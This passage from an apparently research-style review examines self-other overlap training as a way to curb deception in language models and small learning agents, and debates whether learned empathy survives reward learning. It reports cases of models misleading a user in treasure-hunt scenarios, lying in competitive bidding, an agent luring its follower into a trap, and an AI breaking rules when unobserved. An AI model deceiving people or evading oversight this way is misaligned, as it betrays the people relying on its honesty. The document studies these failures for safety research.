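Treasure Hunt and Escape Room are new stories with the same structure, in which Bob asks for a hint about a treasure or a key. The two larger models became almost completely honest in both. Mistral still misled Bob in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59.2% of the escape rooms, which is close to what guessing would produce. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Carauleanu and colleagues trained Mistral on the difference between its output probabilities instead of a hidden layer, and the pattern was reversed, with deceptive answers falling from 98.4% to 57.8% in the treasure hunt but only from 100% to 94.6% in the escape room. At least in a small model, how far the effect spreads seems to depend on training details that have little to do with self and other.

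### Honest answers with more than one explanation

In all of these scenarios, Bob wants the same object as the model, so the results fit at least three explanations. The model may have stopped exploiting Bob's ignorance, started to treat his goal as its own, or simply learnt to name the room with the valuable object, whoever asks.

Suppose that Bob wanted the plastic fork in the bedroom instead of the espresso machine in the dining room. A model that had become honest and helpful would send him to the bedroom, but a model that projected its own goal onto him, or one that always named the valuable object's room, would send him to the dining room. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, includes this kind of control in its checklist. It recommends that researchers show that a method changes the target behaviour more than it changes closely related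 behaviour, and that they try to rule out a competing explanation. Carauleanu and colleagues report where their method failed, which is also on the checklist, but they didn't run a test like the one with the fork.

Two sample answers add to the doubt, because neither explanation mentions being truthful or helping Bob. After training, a model named the dining room, where the espresso machine was, and explained that the fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". In the other example, it sent Bob to the playroom because a gaming computer would probably be in the room where people used it most, although the prompt gave the computer's location. However, a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

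The internal measurements also give mixed support. The average difference between "self" and "other" activations fell by about a quarter in Mistral and about half in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, even though deceptive answers had fallen by 91 percentage points. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers instead, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. Training had acted on one of those layers, so the change may well be real. But the researchers chose this measure after the first had shown no effect, so it is weaker evidence that greater overlap caused the honest answers.

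Narrow training can change how often a model lies without any attempt to merge self and other. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits, and the average number of deceptive lies on a test rose from 1.03 to 1.44. So a change in lying after a short fine-tuning run is weak evidence about which internal change caused it.

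### What the models could still do

If competence depends on telling self from other, training that blurs the two should make a model less capable. The MT-Bench scores are weak evidence of a small loss of capability. Mistral's score didn't fall, while Gemma and CalmeRys, the two models whose deceptive answers fell most, each lost about 5%. But any short fine-tuning run can lower a general score a little, and the study didn't compare these results with training on unrelated prompts. Most questions on a general test also don't require a model to track who believes what, so a model could lose much of that ability and still score well.

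The Perspectives test addresses the ability directly. The model must say where Bob thinks an object is after he and the model have each found one in a different room. But the high scores are weak evidence, because the test is very easy. The prompt includes which room Bob explored, that the object was there, and that Bob talked about seeing it, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the room that appears next to Bob's name.

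Bob's belief is also true, since both rooms contain such an object. The seller with the worn brakes has to keep track of someone else's belief that contradicts what she knows, and so does a player who wants to correct a mistaken teammate. Ackerman's game would be a harder test of the trained models. If they still told the teammate about the banana but no longer lied to opponents, the method would have removed deception while preserving the ability to track false beliefs.

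### An agent that stops reacting to its follower

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on small agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). A blue agent and a red agent move around a space with two landmarks. One is the goal, and the other traps the red agent. Only the blue agent knows which landmark is the goal, so the red agent follows the blue one.

The researchers trained one blue agent with no reason to deceive, and it went straight to the goal. They rewarded another when the red agent was near the trap, and it learnt to head for the trap first whenever the red agent was following. To measure overlap, they recorded the blue agent's activations while the red agent was out of sight, and again after editing the blue agent's input so that the red agent seemed to be nearby. A smaller difference between the two sets of activations meant higher overlap.

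The honest agent had higher overlap than the deceptive one. Overlap distinguished the two 94% of the time with 100 to 500 episodes per run, and every time with more episodes. But the measure depends on how strongly the blue agent reacts to the red agent's presence. An agent that ignored everybody would have a difference of zero, the highest possible overlap, while a kind agent that blocked the red agent from reaching the trap would have low overlap, because it would have to react to the red agent's position. The honest agent scored well because its task didn't require it to pay attention to its follower.

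The researchers then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with a loss that had two parts:

L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

MSE is the mean squared error, the same average squared difference as before. The first part makes the activations with and without the red agent more alike. The second, called a capability term, penalises the agent for moving at a different velocity from the original deceptive agent in the same situation. This is meant to stop the first part from ruining the agent's skills.

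The training step starts from moments when the red agent is out of sight, so the capability term seems mainly to preserve how the blue agent moves when alone. Together, the two parts train the blue agent to move the same way when followed as it does when alone, presumably straight to the goal. After training, its behaviour was much closer to the honest agent's than to the deceptive agent's. But the capability term does little to preserve skills that depend on noticing the other agent, which are the skills in dispute.

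The experiment offers some evidence about capability pressure, because the reward for trapping the red agent stayed in place throughout. Overlap training overcame that reward while the agent was being trained on both. The experiment didn't test whether the deception would come back if the overlap loss were removed and training continued with the reward alone.

### Whether the effect would last

The language-model experiment leaves the same gap, because the researchers imposed overlap on finished models and measured the result straight away, without training them further on tasks that reward lying. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the scenarios are a few sentences long. Nobody outside AE Studio seems to have published a replication. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) accept that the method can produce behaviour that looks aligned, which is their only comment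 on the results. They object that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly locate a model's representations of itself and of others.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that competition can push language models towards deception. In its experiments, pairs of models bid for contracts. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and the client saw only the bidders' claims. After a session, a bidder reflected on what had happened and rewrote its strategy. In a setting that permitted deception, one such revision raised Qwen3-Max's share of wins from 12% to 56%, and the model also made more false claims. Strategies that relied on lying carried over to new contracts better than honest ones.

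The revised strategies were written instructions and the models' weights stayed the same, so this doesn't test what training does to internal overlap. The bidders were also often dishonest from the start, with every model making at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single bids even when nobody had mentioned deception. Permission to deceive made the bids more dishonest but didn't clearly win more contracts. Still, a model with high overlap that was trained with these incentives would gain from any change that let it mislead the client again.

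A small amount of later training might be enough. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues, who found that making as little as 1% of the training samples misaligned could reduce honest behaviour by more than 20%. Their models hadn't gone through overlap training, which might or might not make a model more resistant.

### The sandwich objection

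Steven Byrnes raises a more basic problem, which he considers serious enough to make the whole proposal unworkable. If a person asks an AI assistant for a sandwich, the assistant has to represent that the person is hungry and wants the sandwich, and that it should make the sandwich for the person, not for itself. An assistant that treated "you want a sandwich" and "I want a sandwich" as the same thought would be useless, and if it were powerful, it would be dangerous.

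The fork test is a version of this objection. The burglar scenario can't reveal the problem because Bob and the model want the same thing, so the right room for one is also right for the other. But an assistant usually works for people whose needs differ from any it may have.

Carauleanu and colleagues discuss the general worry and say they want to reduce only the unnecessary distinctions between self and other, keeping those that a task requires. In the language models, they adjusted a single layer and used prompts about one narrow kind of situation. They expect larger experiments to include a capability term like the one in the game. They compare this term to a standard safeguard in training from human feedback, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

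This is a reasonable answer to the fear that overlap training must destroy a model's sense of who is who. The Perspectives results also fit it, though the test was easy. But the answer assumes that the capability term will preserve the useful distinctions and not the deceptive ones. The term preserves whatever improves the score its designers chose. If that score includes profit from selling bicycles, the term will also preserve the seller's ability to lie about the brakes. If the designers leave out every task where deception could raise the score, they also leave out negotiation and confidential work, where the assistant most needs to know who knows what.

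### Can the useful distinctions survive without the deceptive ones?

A toy calculation shows why this matters. Let d be the size of the internal difference between an agent's handling of its own case and of someone else's. Suppose each unit of difference earns the agent u from useful work and r from deception, and that maintaining the difference costs d²/2. Overlap training adds a penalty of λd²/2. The agent then does best at

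d = (u + r) / (1 + λ)

With u = 3 and r = 1, the best difference is 4 without the penalty and 1 with a penalty of λ = 3. The agent earns three quarters less from deception, but also from useful work. If the trainer later drops the penalty and keeps the rewards, the best difference goes back to 4.

Now suppose that the useful and deceptive differences are separate, and that the trainer can penalise the deceptive one alone. The useful difference stays at 3, and the deceptive one falls from 1 to 0.25. The answer to Byrnes works in this case but fails in the other. Even here, the deceptive difference would return if the penalty stopped while lying was still advantageous.

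For beliefs, the single difference looks more realistic. "The buyer doesn't know about the brakes" is the same information whether the seller uses it to warn him or to cheat him, so training can't remove it from the cheating and leave it in the warning. How she uses it depends on her goals and on how much she values his interests. In the terms of the first section, the place to look for a separation is valuation and the choice of action, while ownership information has to stay.

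*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) gives some evidence that a trainer can act at that later stage. The researchers computed an "honesty direction" by averaging the difference between a model's activations in honest and deceptive runs, then added it to the activations of runs they predicted would turn deceptive. Deceptive outcomes fell from 50% to 27%, and honest ones rose from 50% to 71.6%. The method didn't involve blurring the model's distinction between itself and others. However, only 35 of the 48 runs that were originally honest stayed honest, and the direction may also have captured something that merely accompanied honesty in those tasks.

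A trainer could also penalise the result of deception directly, using a measure of how far the listener's beliefs have moved from the truth, like the one that best matched people's ratings. A model would then need a better idea of what the listener believes to avoid the penalty, just as the honest seller has to notice that the buyer thinks the brakes are fine before she can correct him. But the penalty would also apply to deception meant to be tactful or to protect someone, as when the man hiding his friend wants the ex-husband to stay mistaken.

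Byrnes's own proposal, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, also keeps the distinction and changes what the agent finds rewarding. Under what he calls Sympathy Reward, an agent is rewarded when it thinks a friend feels pleasure and penalized when it thinks the friend is suffering. The agent has to know that the pleasure is the friend's. Byrnes doesn't expect sympathy alone to make an agent honest, since an agent that cared only about people's pleasure might drug them. He looks to Approval Reward for honesty. This reward comes from thinking that somebody else thinks well of you, and in people it grows into pride in being truthful.

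On this account, honesty needs a fairly sharp model of other minds. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which requires imagining what another person would learn and how he would look to them. He is unsure whether this motive would hold in an AI powerful enough to have no realistic chance of being caught.

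## Does learning from reward remove empathy that began as a generalisation from oneself?

Byrnes wants designers to build sympathy into an AI's rewards because he doesn't expect accidental sympathy to last. In *Against empathy-by-default* (October 2024), he argues that if an agent's pleasure in its own experiences spills over to other people's, ordinary learning removes the spillover almost as soon as it appears. On his account, watching other people eat is enough for this to happen, even if the agent has no rival to outwit or buyer to deceive.

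### Tofu, feta and somebody else's lunch

Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may well feel good about feta the first time she sees it. That feeling stops mattering once she tastes the feta, or earlier if somebody tells her it is a different food. Adults form separate opinions of the two.

Byrnes thinks the same goes for a person's own lunch and her friend's. Both involve somebody eating tofu, but only her own lunch requires her to chew and fills her stomach. A world model that didn't represent this difference would make terrible predictions, so any competent one represents it, and the reward model can use it. Each time the reward model predicts pleasure from the friend's lunch, none arrives, and the gap between predicted and actual reward, called a prediction error, lowers the next prediction. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes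 doubts the effect would last five minutes.

Byrnes concedes that learning from reward leaves shared meaning intact. Thinking about one's own happiness and thinking about a friend's probably activate some of the same neurons, and prediction errors about reward should not change that, because what a person knows about happiness is true of both. In the terms of the first section, the content stays shared and the ownership information is accurate, but the valuation separates. He also thinks the shared content may be part of whatever evolved mechanisms make people care about others.

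Byrnes argues that people are good at transferring a feeling only when the reason for it transfers too. He was replying to a commenter who suggested that people understand others by analogy with themselves, so some of the feeling should spill over. In his fork example, a woman who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same enjoyment from feta. If she only picks up tofu because she likes the taste, she can't tell from the way the fork goes in whether she will like feta. Similarly, a sociopath who sees someone punch his friend may briefly think of how it would feel to be punched himself. But he dislikes punches because they hurt, and this one doesn't hurt him, so it doesn't bother him.

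Byrnes accepts that a trace of discomfort might remain, but he considers it far too small to explain why people have submitted to torture for others. That is a good reason to think spillover can't be the whole of human empathy, but it leaves open how much would remain in a machine.

### A model with two weights

A very small reward model makes the argument easier to check. Suppose it values a meal at

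V = a + b·s

where s is 1 if the agent eats the meal and 0 if somebody else does. The weight a is the value of a meal whoever eats it, and b is the extra value of eating it oneself. The agent's own meals bring a reward of 1 and other people's bring 0. Both weights start at zero. After each meal, the model changes every weight that contributed to the prediction by the prediction error times a learning rate.

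If the agent has only had its own meals, each error changes a and b by the same amount, so both end at 0.5. The model then predicts the reward from the agent's own meals perfectly, but it also values somebody else's meal at 0.5, although no such meal has brought a reward. Nothing in the agent's experience could have shown which weight should get the credit.

Then the agent watches other people eat. Each time, the model predicts a reward of *a* and gets nothing, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it reduces *a* by a tenth. Ten of these meals in a row reduce *a* from 0.5 to 0.17.

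The model now undervalues the agent's own meals too, at 0.67 instead of 1. The agent's next meal is better than predicted, so both weights rise and a little of the spillover returns. If the agent's own meals alternate with other people's, the weight a is still 0.26 after ten of each and falls below 0.05 only after about fifty of each. With enough mixed experience, the weights settle at a = 0 and b = 1, the only values that predict both kinds of meal correctly.

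In this model the correction always comes, but its speed depends on the learning rate and the order of events. A real mind may correct itself much faster. The child who hears that feta isn't tofu doesn't need fifty bites to learn the difference, and an agent that understands why food is good for it could work out that other people's meals won't feed it. The two-weight model leaves out this kind of reasoning, so it probably overestimates how long spillover would last in a capable agent.

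### When spillover survives

The result changes if the agent benefits from other people's good fortune. Suppose each meal that somebody else eats is worth 0.2 to the agent, perhaps because well-fed companions share more. Then a settles at 0.2 and b at 0.8. Learning preserves the value of the other's meal because that value now correctly predicts the agent's own reward.

A commenter on Byrnes's post thinks that very social animals may live in conditions like these, since their young can't survive alone and do better when those around them do well. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* (Michon, Packheiser and colleagues, 2023) reports that rodents can perceive and share the positive states of other rodents and tend to prefer actions that promote them. The review makes the related suggestion that these tendencies may have lasted partly because they have selfish benefits, since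 approaching an animal in a good state can provide useful information.

Byrnes replies that kindness of this sort ends when the benefit does. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep thinking of driving as bad once he was old enough. People who move to the tropics stop wearing winter coats. Adolescents still depend on their parents' well-being, yet they are notorious for not caring about it. In the model, a would fall towards zero once other people's meals stopped bringing reward.

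The writer Matthew Barnett disagrees. He thinks people learn that hurting others rarely benefits them, and come to hold this as a moral principle, which is why they don't turn on each other as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes points out that most useful habits never become principles. Using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about not using one in a fragile book. Byrnes thinks some habits become morals because people have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett accepts that only some habits become principles, and guesses that these are the ones that make a person easier to trust. His guess resembles Frank's argument about commitment, but it seems to need something beyond reward prediction, because the weight a is only a forecast and nothing in the two-weight model could turn it into a principle.

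Spillover can also survive if something limits how closely the reward model fits its data. Designers often penalise large weights, a technique called weight decay, so that a model doesn't fit accidental details. If p is the share of meals that the agent eats itself and q is the share that others eat, training with such a penalty might minimise

p(a + b − 1)² + q a² + 0.05(a² + b²)

The first two terms are the average squared error on the two kinds of meal, and the last is the penalty. Splitting the credit for the agent's own meals equally between the weights costs less than putting it all on one, since 0.5² + 0.5² is only half of 1². The penalty therefore favours spillover, while errors about other people's meals count against it. The balance depends on how common those meals are:

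| Share of meals eaten by others | Value of another's meal (a) | Extra value of one's own (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With a penalty one tenth as large, the value in the 5% row drops from 0.32 to 0.08. These numbers only illustrate how the pressures trade off and are not evidence about any brain or trained network. People watch others eat every day, so human concern is unlikely to depend on such experiences being rare.

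In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes discusses future artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as widely capable as a person, that learns somewhat as a brain does. He worries that its desires will come to fit its reward function too closely, including the function's mistakes, and he doesn't think weight decay or similar techniques will prevent this. The two-weight model shows one reason they might not. The penalty applies to all weights alike, so a penalty strong enough to blur the distinction between my lunch and yours may also blur the distinction between tofu and feta.

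Byrnes himself gives another exception. Many adults still tense up when they see someone punched in the stomach, though they have never been hit as a result. Tensing needlessly does almost no harm, while failing to tense before a real blow can lead to serious injury. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow only 2% of the time, tensing every time may be worth about fifty false alarms for each real one. It would then make sense for the brain to learn only weakly from false alarms.

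But flinching when someone else is hurt is different from wanting to help them. Byrnes guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe, so he expects it to learn much finer distinctions about value. If so, an agent could lose empathic concern for another person but still flinch when they are hurt, which is something like personal distress.

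### What Millidge and Carauleanu reply

Byrnes first put the prediction-error argument to Millidge in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, using chocolate as his example. Because adults have empathy, he thought something must prevent learning from removing it.

Millidge partly accepts that learning removes this kind of empathy. He thinks people generally lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to both good and bad things they see often. Byrnes suspects that people who stop cringing at violence have mostly learnt to direct their attention elsewhere, because sharing someone's pain is unpleasant. Millidge points out that this explanation works badly for pleasant experiences. If people steered their attention by reward, they should seek out the sight of other people's pleasure rather than grow used to it. This test is useful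 for telling the two explanations apart, but neither writer offers data on it, and both processes could happen in the same person.

Millidge attributes the empathy that remains mainly to circuits that reuse the signal. When the reward model responds to someone else's state, another part of the brain could check whether that person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. This would produce shared happiness for a friend and schadenfreude for a rival. In support, he cites a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups showed an initial burst of empathy towards their own side and the other side alike. Their response to the other side then weakened, while their response to their own side grew. This fits the idea that the brain keeps a basic response and adjusts it later, but an innate mechanism that never relied on spillover could produce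 the same pattern.

Byrnes asked how such a circuit would work in detail, and later described Millidge's answer as a bit vague. Still, both think that evolved machinery helps to make human concern last. Millidge thinks it builds on spillover, whereas Byrnes thinks it builds on shared meaning and produces its own reward. The commenter who described social animals adds that territorial mammals and most other animals don't show general empathy, which is a difficulty for any theory in which a common mammalian brain design is enough to produce it.

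Neither of them expects unaided spillover to last in a strongly optimised AI, and Millidge conceded this when he first discussed the idea. One commenter on his post thought the optimisation wouldn't have to be strong to remove it, because telling self from other is easy and the agent has plenty of data to learn it from. Another compared evolution with gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. A harmless flinch might survive evolution. But if an agent changed its plans to avoid the flinch, as a rat does when it gives up food, it would lose reward, and gradient descent would adjust the weights in response.

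Millidge hopes that designers can keep the pressure low enough to preserve empathy. He suggests, among other things, penalising an AI for departing from human behaviour, limiting its computing time, and making it care less about the distant future. These measures would reduce performance, though he thinks developers may be able to accept some loss. Most of them limit how hard an agent pursues its goals rather than how its reward model learns, so an agent with little time to plan would still learn that it gets no reward when someone else eats.

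Carauleanu, whose experiments used training to increase overlap, has also discussed the problem with Byrnes. He accepts that prediction errors push an agent away from overlap, but doesn't expect them to remove it fully in humans or AI agents, because stronger incentives favour keeping it. He tentatively suggests that a brain may treat another's small reward as a gamble worth taking, so that the error is too small to matter. Monkeys similarly gamble when the amounts of juice are small and avoid risk when they are large.

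Byrnes answers with an example. A sign says that some biscuits contain peanut butter, and a trusted friend who has just eaten one confirms it. Someone who only likes plain biscuits won't take one on the off chance that both the sign and the friend are wrong. People have even less doubt about who is eating the biscuit. This seems to be a decisive objection to the gambling explanation, since a taste for risk makes no difference when nothing is uncertain. Carauleanu replied that he too expects the brain to have special mechanisms that prevent the unlearning.

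Carauleanu's more general point about competing incentives still holds despite the objection, and it resembles the case where others' meals are worth 0.2 to the agent. The agent would keep some concern for others as it learned if its rewards depended on how they fared. But somebody would have to arrange those rewards, and Carauleanu himself says the benefits of overlap will last only if people find ways to make the good incentives dominate.

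### How a brain could withhold the correction

In his exchange with Millidge, Byrnes suggested that the brain might detect when a thought is about someone else's feelings and then send no error signal. He develops this idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Evolution can't simply write "keep caring about your friends" into the genome, because each brain learns its concepts from scratch and the genome has no way to know which neurons will come to represent a friend. Byrnes compares this to editing the code that trains an image classifier. No edit would make the finished classifier confused about the tyres of one particular car and nothing else. But genes can build crude detectors for faces and voices, and they can control when a part of the brain learns. His proposal uses both:

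1. While a woman is paying attention to her own body, a predictor in her brain learns which of her thoughts go with which bodily feelings. It learns, for example, that the idea of being stressed goes with actual stress.
2. When she sees a face or hears a voice, a signal marks that she is thinking of another person. For a fraction of a second, it also draws her attention away from her own body.
3. Any ideas about feelings that are now active in her mind describe how the other person seems to feel. The predictor responds to them as usual, but its learning rate is zero, so it doesn't change when her own body fails to match.
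4. An innate circuit combines the signal with the predictor's output to produce Sympathy Reward if the other person is a friend, and the reverse if he is an enemy.

Byrnes illustrates this with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor in her employee's brain has learnt that talking to Zoe is stressful for him. A separate one, trained only on his own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe seems stressed. His brain can therefore track both how a situation feels to him and how it seems to feel to her. Byrnes thinks the brain protects its knowledge in other settings too. For example, someone who is daydreaming uses what she has learnt about how things look, but the daydream doesn't change that knowledge.

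The innate circuit in the last step changes the prediction-error argument, because a friend's pleasure brings a real reward. If the circuit gives a reward of 0.2 for that pleasure, the weight a in the two-weight model settles at 0.2, and further learning keeps it there. Only the predictor of the friend's feelings needs protection from correction, and it has that protection because it learns only when the woman is attending to her own feelings.

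*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains the difference with the example of a woman who sees a large spider and closes her eyes. If only the sight of the spider triggered innate punishment, closing her eyes would end it. Her fear might linger because a hidden spider resembles a visible one, but she would gradually learn that hidden spiders are fine. If the thought of a nearby spider can also trigger the punishment, her fear remains an accurate prediction and doesn't fade. Similarly, if it hurts to think about a friend who is suffering abroad, the brain has no false prediction to correct.

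The proposal explains how concern could last in a brain that also learns quickly from its errors, but there is little direct evidence for it. Byrnes says his confidence falls as the article goes on, and he can only guess where in the brain the signal for thinking of another person is. Researchers could look for the signal by finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing its outputs and studying the target cells one at a time. He cites a study in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them, which fits a switch between friend and enemy. But he adds that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He has kept the central idea, and the abstract of the 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still lists control over learning rates among its ingredients.

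Even if the brain protects sympathy from correction, people can learn to avoid situations that trigger it. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so sympathy gives a person reason both to help and to think about something else. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter, or is doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to suffering. He suggests that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, a trait others would admire, and that anxiety can hold their attention against their will. An agent with only sympathy might learn to avoid thinking about other people's suffering nearly every time, even though its valuation of that suffering hadn't changed.

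### What an AI would need

A standard learning algorithm has no signal to indicate when it is thinking of another person, so seeing someone else eat changes its reward model like any other observation. Byrnes therefore expects that designers would have to build in some equivalent of the brain's protection against this.

*Perils* explains the problem with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers a man a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that will vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody will ever find out. He refuses because the thought of their suffering is immediately unpleasant. He has never met an alien, and these may not even have faces, but his brain has learnt from the people around him what suffering is like, and it doesn't unlearn this when nobody is there.

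Byrnes contrasts him with an AI whose rewards depend only on outward events, such as its actions and what its trainers observe. If it gains by breaking a rule and isn't caught, it receives only the reward for the gain. Learning then makes rule-breaking more attractive, and the AI may go on to do worse things. Any spillover it had towards the people it harmed would be another wrong forecast.

To copy the brain's solution, designers would need a reward that depends on what the AI believes others feel, a way to detect when it is thinking about them, and a rule that stops the relevant updates at those moments. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes finding code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem. Byrnes has also considered a more direct method, in which engineers would find a concept such as human flourishing inside a trained system, make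 it a very strong desire, and change the learning rule so that the desire can't fade. He proposed a version of this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it.

He thinks switching off the learning of desires after a fixed time is too crude. More selective limits also have drawbacks, because values that no longer change must still guide the system in situations it has never met. These limits would also preserve errors. Some people feel strongly about the suffering of teddy bears, and an AI whose sympathy was protected from change might likewise keep spending effort on things that can't suffer.

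The agent might be able to protect its concern for others. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that it expected to change its desires. But spillover is corrected by ordinary sights, such as other people's lunches, which are hard to avoid. The agent would have to alter its own learning algorithm instead, which is easier for a program than for a person.

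All of this concerns agents that learn their values from reward. A language model first learns to predict human text, much of which expresses concern for others, and predicting that text correctly produces no error that would remove the concern. Byrnes thinks present language models behave fairly well mainly because they imitate people. He expects later systems to learn more from reward and less from imitation, which would make his argument apply to them more directly.

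### When another person's happiness pays

Psychologists at the University of Southern California have tested whether people come to care about someone whose happiness brings them money. Zhang and Hackel presented early results at a conference in *Learning Empathy Via Pavlovian Conditioning* (2023). The full study, *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States.

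According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's account of the study, participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show what the participant had gained or lost. For some participants, the character's happiness predicted a gain. For others, the pairing was incongruent, so the character's happiness predicted a loss and its unhappiness a gain.

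Participants then saw the same character in new scenes without any rewards. Those who had learnt that the character's happiness brought rewards reported more empathy towards it. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at its positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and choosing the card it would like sometimes meant giving up points. The same group was more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another. Wachtel calls the effect subtle but meaningful.

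These results support the idea that people can learn to value another's happiness because it predicts their own reward, as in the case where *a* settles at 0.2. They are also some evidence against Byrnes's claim that kindness learnt for gain stops as soon as the situation changes. Some of the learnt concern remained in the new scenes, even though they gave no reward and the preferred gift card could mean losing points.

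These results are much weaker evidence against rapid unlearning through prediction errors. In the two-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 0.2 would still be 0.12 after five unrewarded scenes, so an agent that was steadily losing its concern would still show some. To test how long the effect lasts, researchers would have to keep pairing the character's happiness with a gain of zero and measure how quickly reported empathy fell. The participants who learnt the opposite pairing may also have come to care less than they did at the start. If so, part of the difference between the groups reflects empathy lost by these participants rather than empathy gained by the others.

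The concern in these experiments also began with payment, which spillover doesn't need. Participants learnt to value the character's happiness because they had been paid when the character was happy. All of them already had human social instincts. Byrnes suggests that people tend to see someone as a friend after good things happen around that person, and that an innate circuit then makes the friend's happiness rewarding. If the payments made participants see the character as a friend, the concern that remained after the payments stopped may have come from this instinct, which an AI wouldn't have unless somebody built it in.

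## Do trained neural networks share or separate self and other, and does size matter?

The spillover argument depends on a network representing its own states and other agents' states in similar ways. Researchers can check this by recording the network's internal activity, but the usual measures of overlap can give conflicting results for the same network.

### Measuring overlap

A tiny network could use two units to represent either its own pain or a woman's. The first unit switches on whenever somebody is in pain, and the second switches on whenever the state is the network's own. Its own pain produces the activity (1, 1), and hers produces (1, 0). The first unit represents pain identically in both cases, and the second always distinguishes the network's pain from hers. A large network could use the same arrangement, though content and owner would usually correspond to directions (patterns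 across many units) instead of single units.

Another network has separate content, with one unit for its own pain and one for hers, so its activity is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The table compares the two networks, along with a version of the first whose owner unit is three times as active.

| | Own pain | Her pain | Average squared difference | Unit that responds to both? | Owner readable? | Does a pain detector learnt from own cases work on hers? |
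|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared content | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared content, strong owner unit | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate content | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | No | Yes | No |

The average squared difference, which Carauleanu and colleagues used, ranks the network with a strong owner unit as having the least overlap, even though that network uses exactly the same content for self and other. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two patterns and ignores their size, does better here, but it also drops from 0.71 to 0.32 when the owner unit becomes stronger.

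Looking for units that respond to both cases gives the right answer in this example, but in a real network it can miss content spread over many units and pick up units that respond to anything alarming.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the network's activity. A probe could identify whose pain it is in all three networks, so its success shows that a network contains ownership information but not whether the content is shared. The last column is a better test of sharing. It is also the closest to spillover, because a reward model is a readout that learns from the agent's own experience.

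Neuroscientists sometimes measure how similar brain activity is between two interacting animals, which is different from measuring how similarly one brain represents self and other. *Using Optogenetic Dyadic Animal Models to Elucidate the Neural Basis*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which activity in the prefrontal cortex of two mice rose and fell together as they interacted. The correlation depended on the interaction and predicted which mouse would be dominant. But two animals with completely separate models of self and other could show the same correlation. If each has a unit that tracks the other's state, that unit will follow activity in the other's brain.

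### Frog and Toad

In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation from the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) looked for units that respond to both players' distress in a simple game. The players, Frog and Toad, move along a strip 32 spaces wide. Rough ground drains their energy, and a player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps. The strip scrolls only if both players keep moving, so a stuck player soon holds up its partner. A player can hop one space, jump for a fly, use one unit of energy to leap five spaces, or give up one unit so that its partner gains two.

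Wyrick generated about six million positions from random play, wrote a rule that approximates Frog's best action in each, and trained the networks to copy the rule's outputs instead of learning by playing. The networks had one to three hidden layers with 5 to 50 units each. Wyrick tried 50 configurations and saved more than 3,500 snapshots during training.

For each snapshot, Wyrick calculated an index of mirror-neuron-like activity:

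index = (1/N) Σ min(Δ_Frog, Δ_Toad)

Δ_Frog is how much a unit's average activity rises when only Frog is in distress, compared with when neither player is. Δ_Toad is the same for Toad, and N is the number of units. A unit's score is the smaller of its two Δ values, so it is high only if the unit responds to both players' distress. In one network, a unit's activity rose from 0.005 to 0.048 for Frog's distress and to 0.040 for Toad's, so its score was 0.035. Another unit responded strongly to Toad's distress but became slightly less active for Frog's, so its score was below zero.

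Four of the 17 units in that network's first layer responded to both players' distress, and two responded mainly to Toad's. So even a very small network can have both a shared signal for distress and information about whose distress it is.

Surprisingly, the shared distress signal mainly drove a unit that promoted leaping, which gets Frog off the rough ground. One route to helping used only the Toad-specific units. A second combined them with the shared units, but its strongest input was still Toad-specific. Wyrick interprets this mixed route as a working counterpart of empathy. The leaping route looks more like personal distress, while helping depended on identifying who was in trouble, as it did for the players who corrected a mistaken teammate. The rule gave helping as the answer when it was Frog's best move, so helping isn't evidence of concern.

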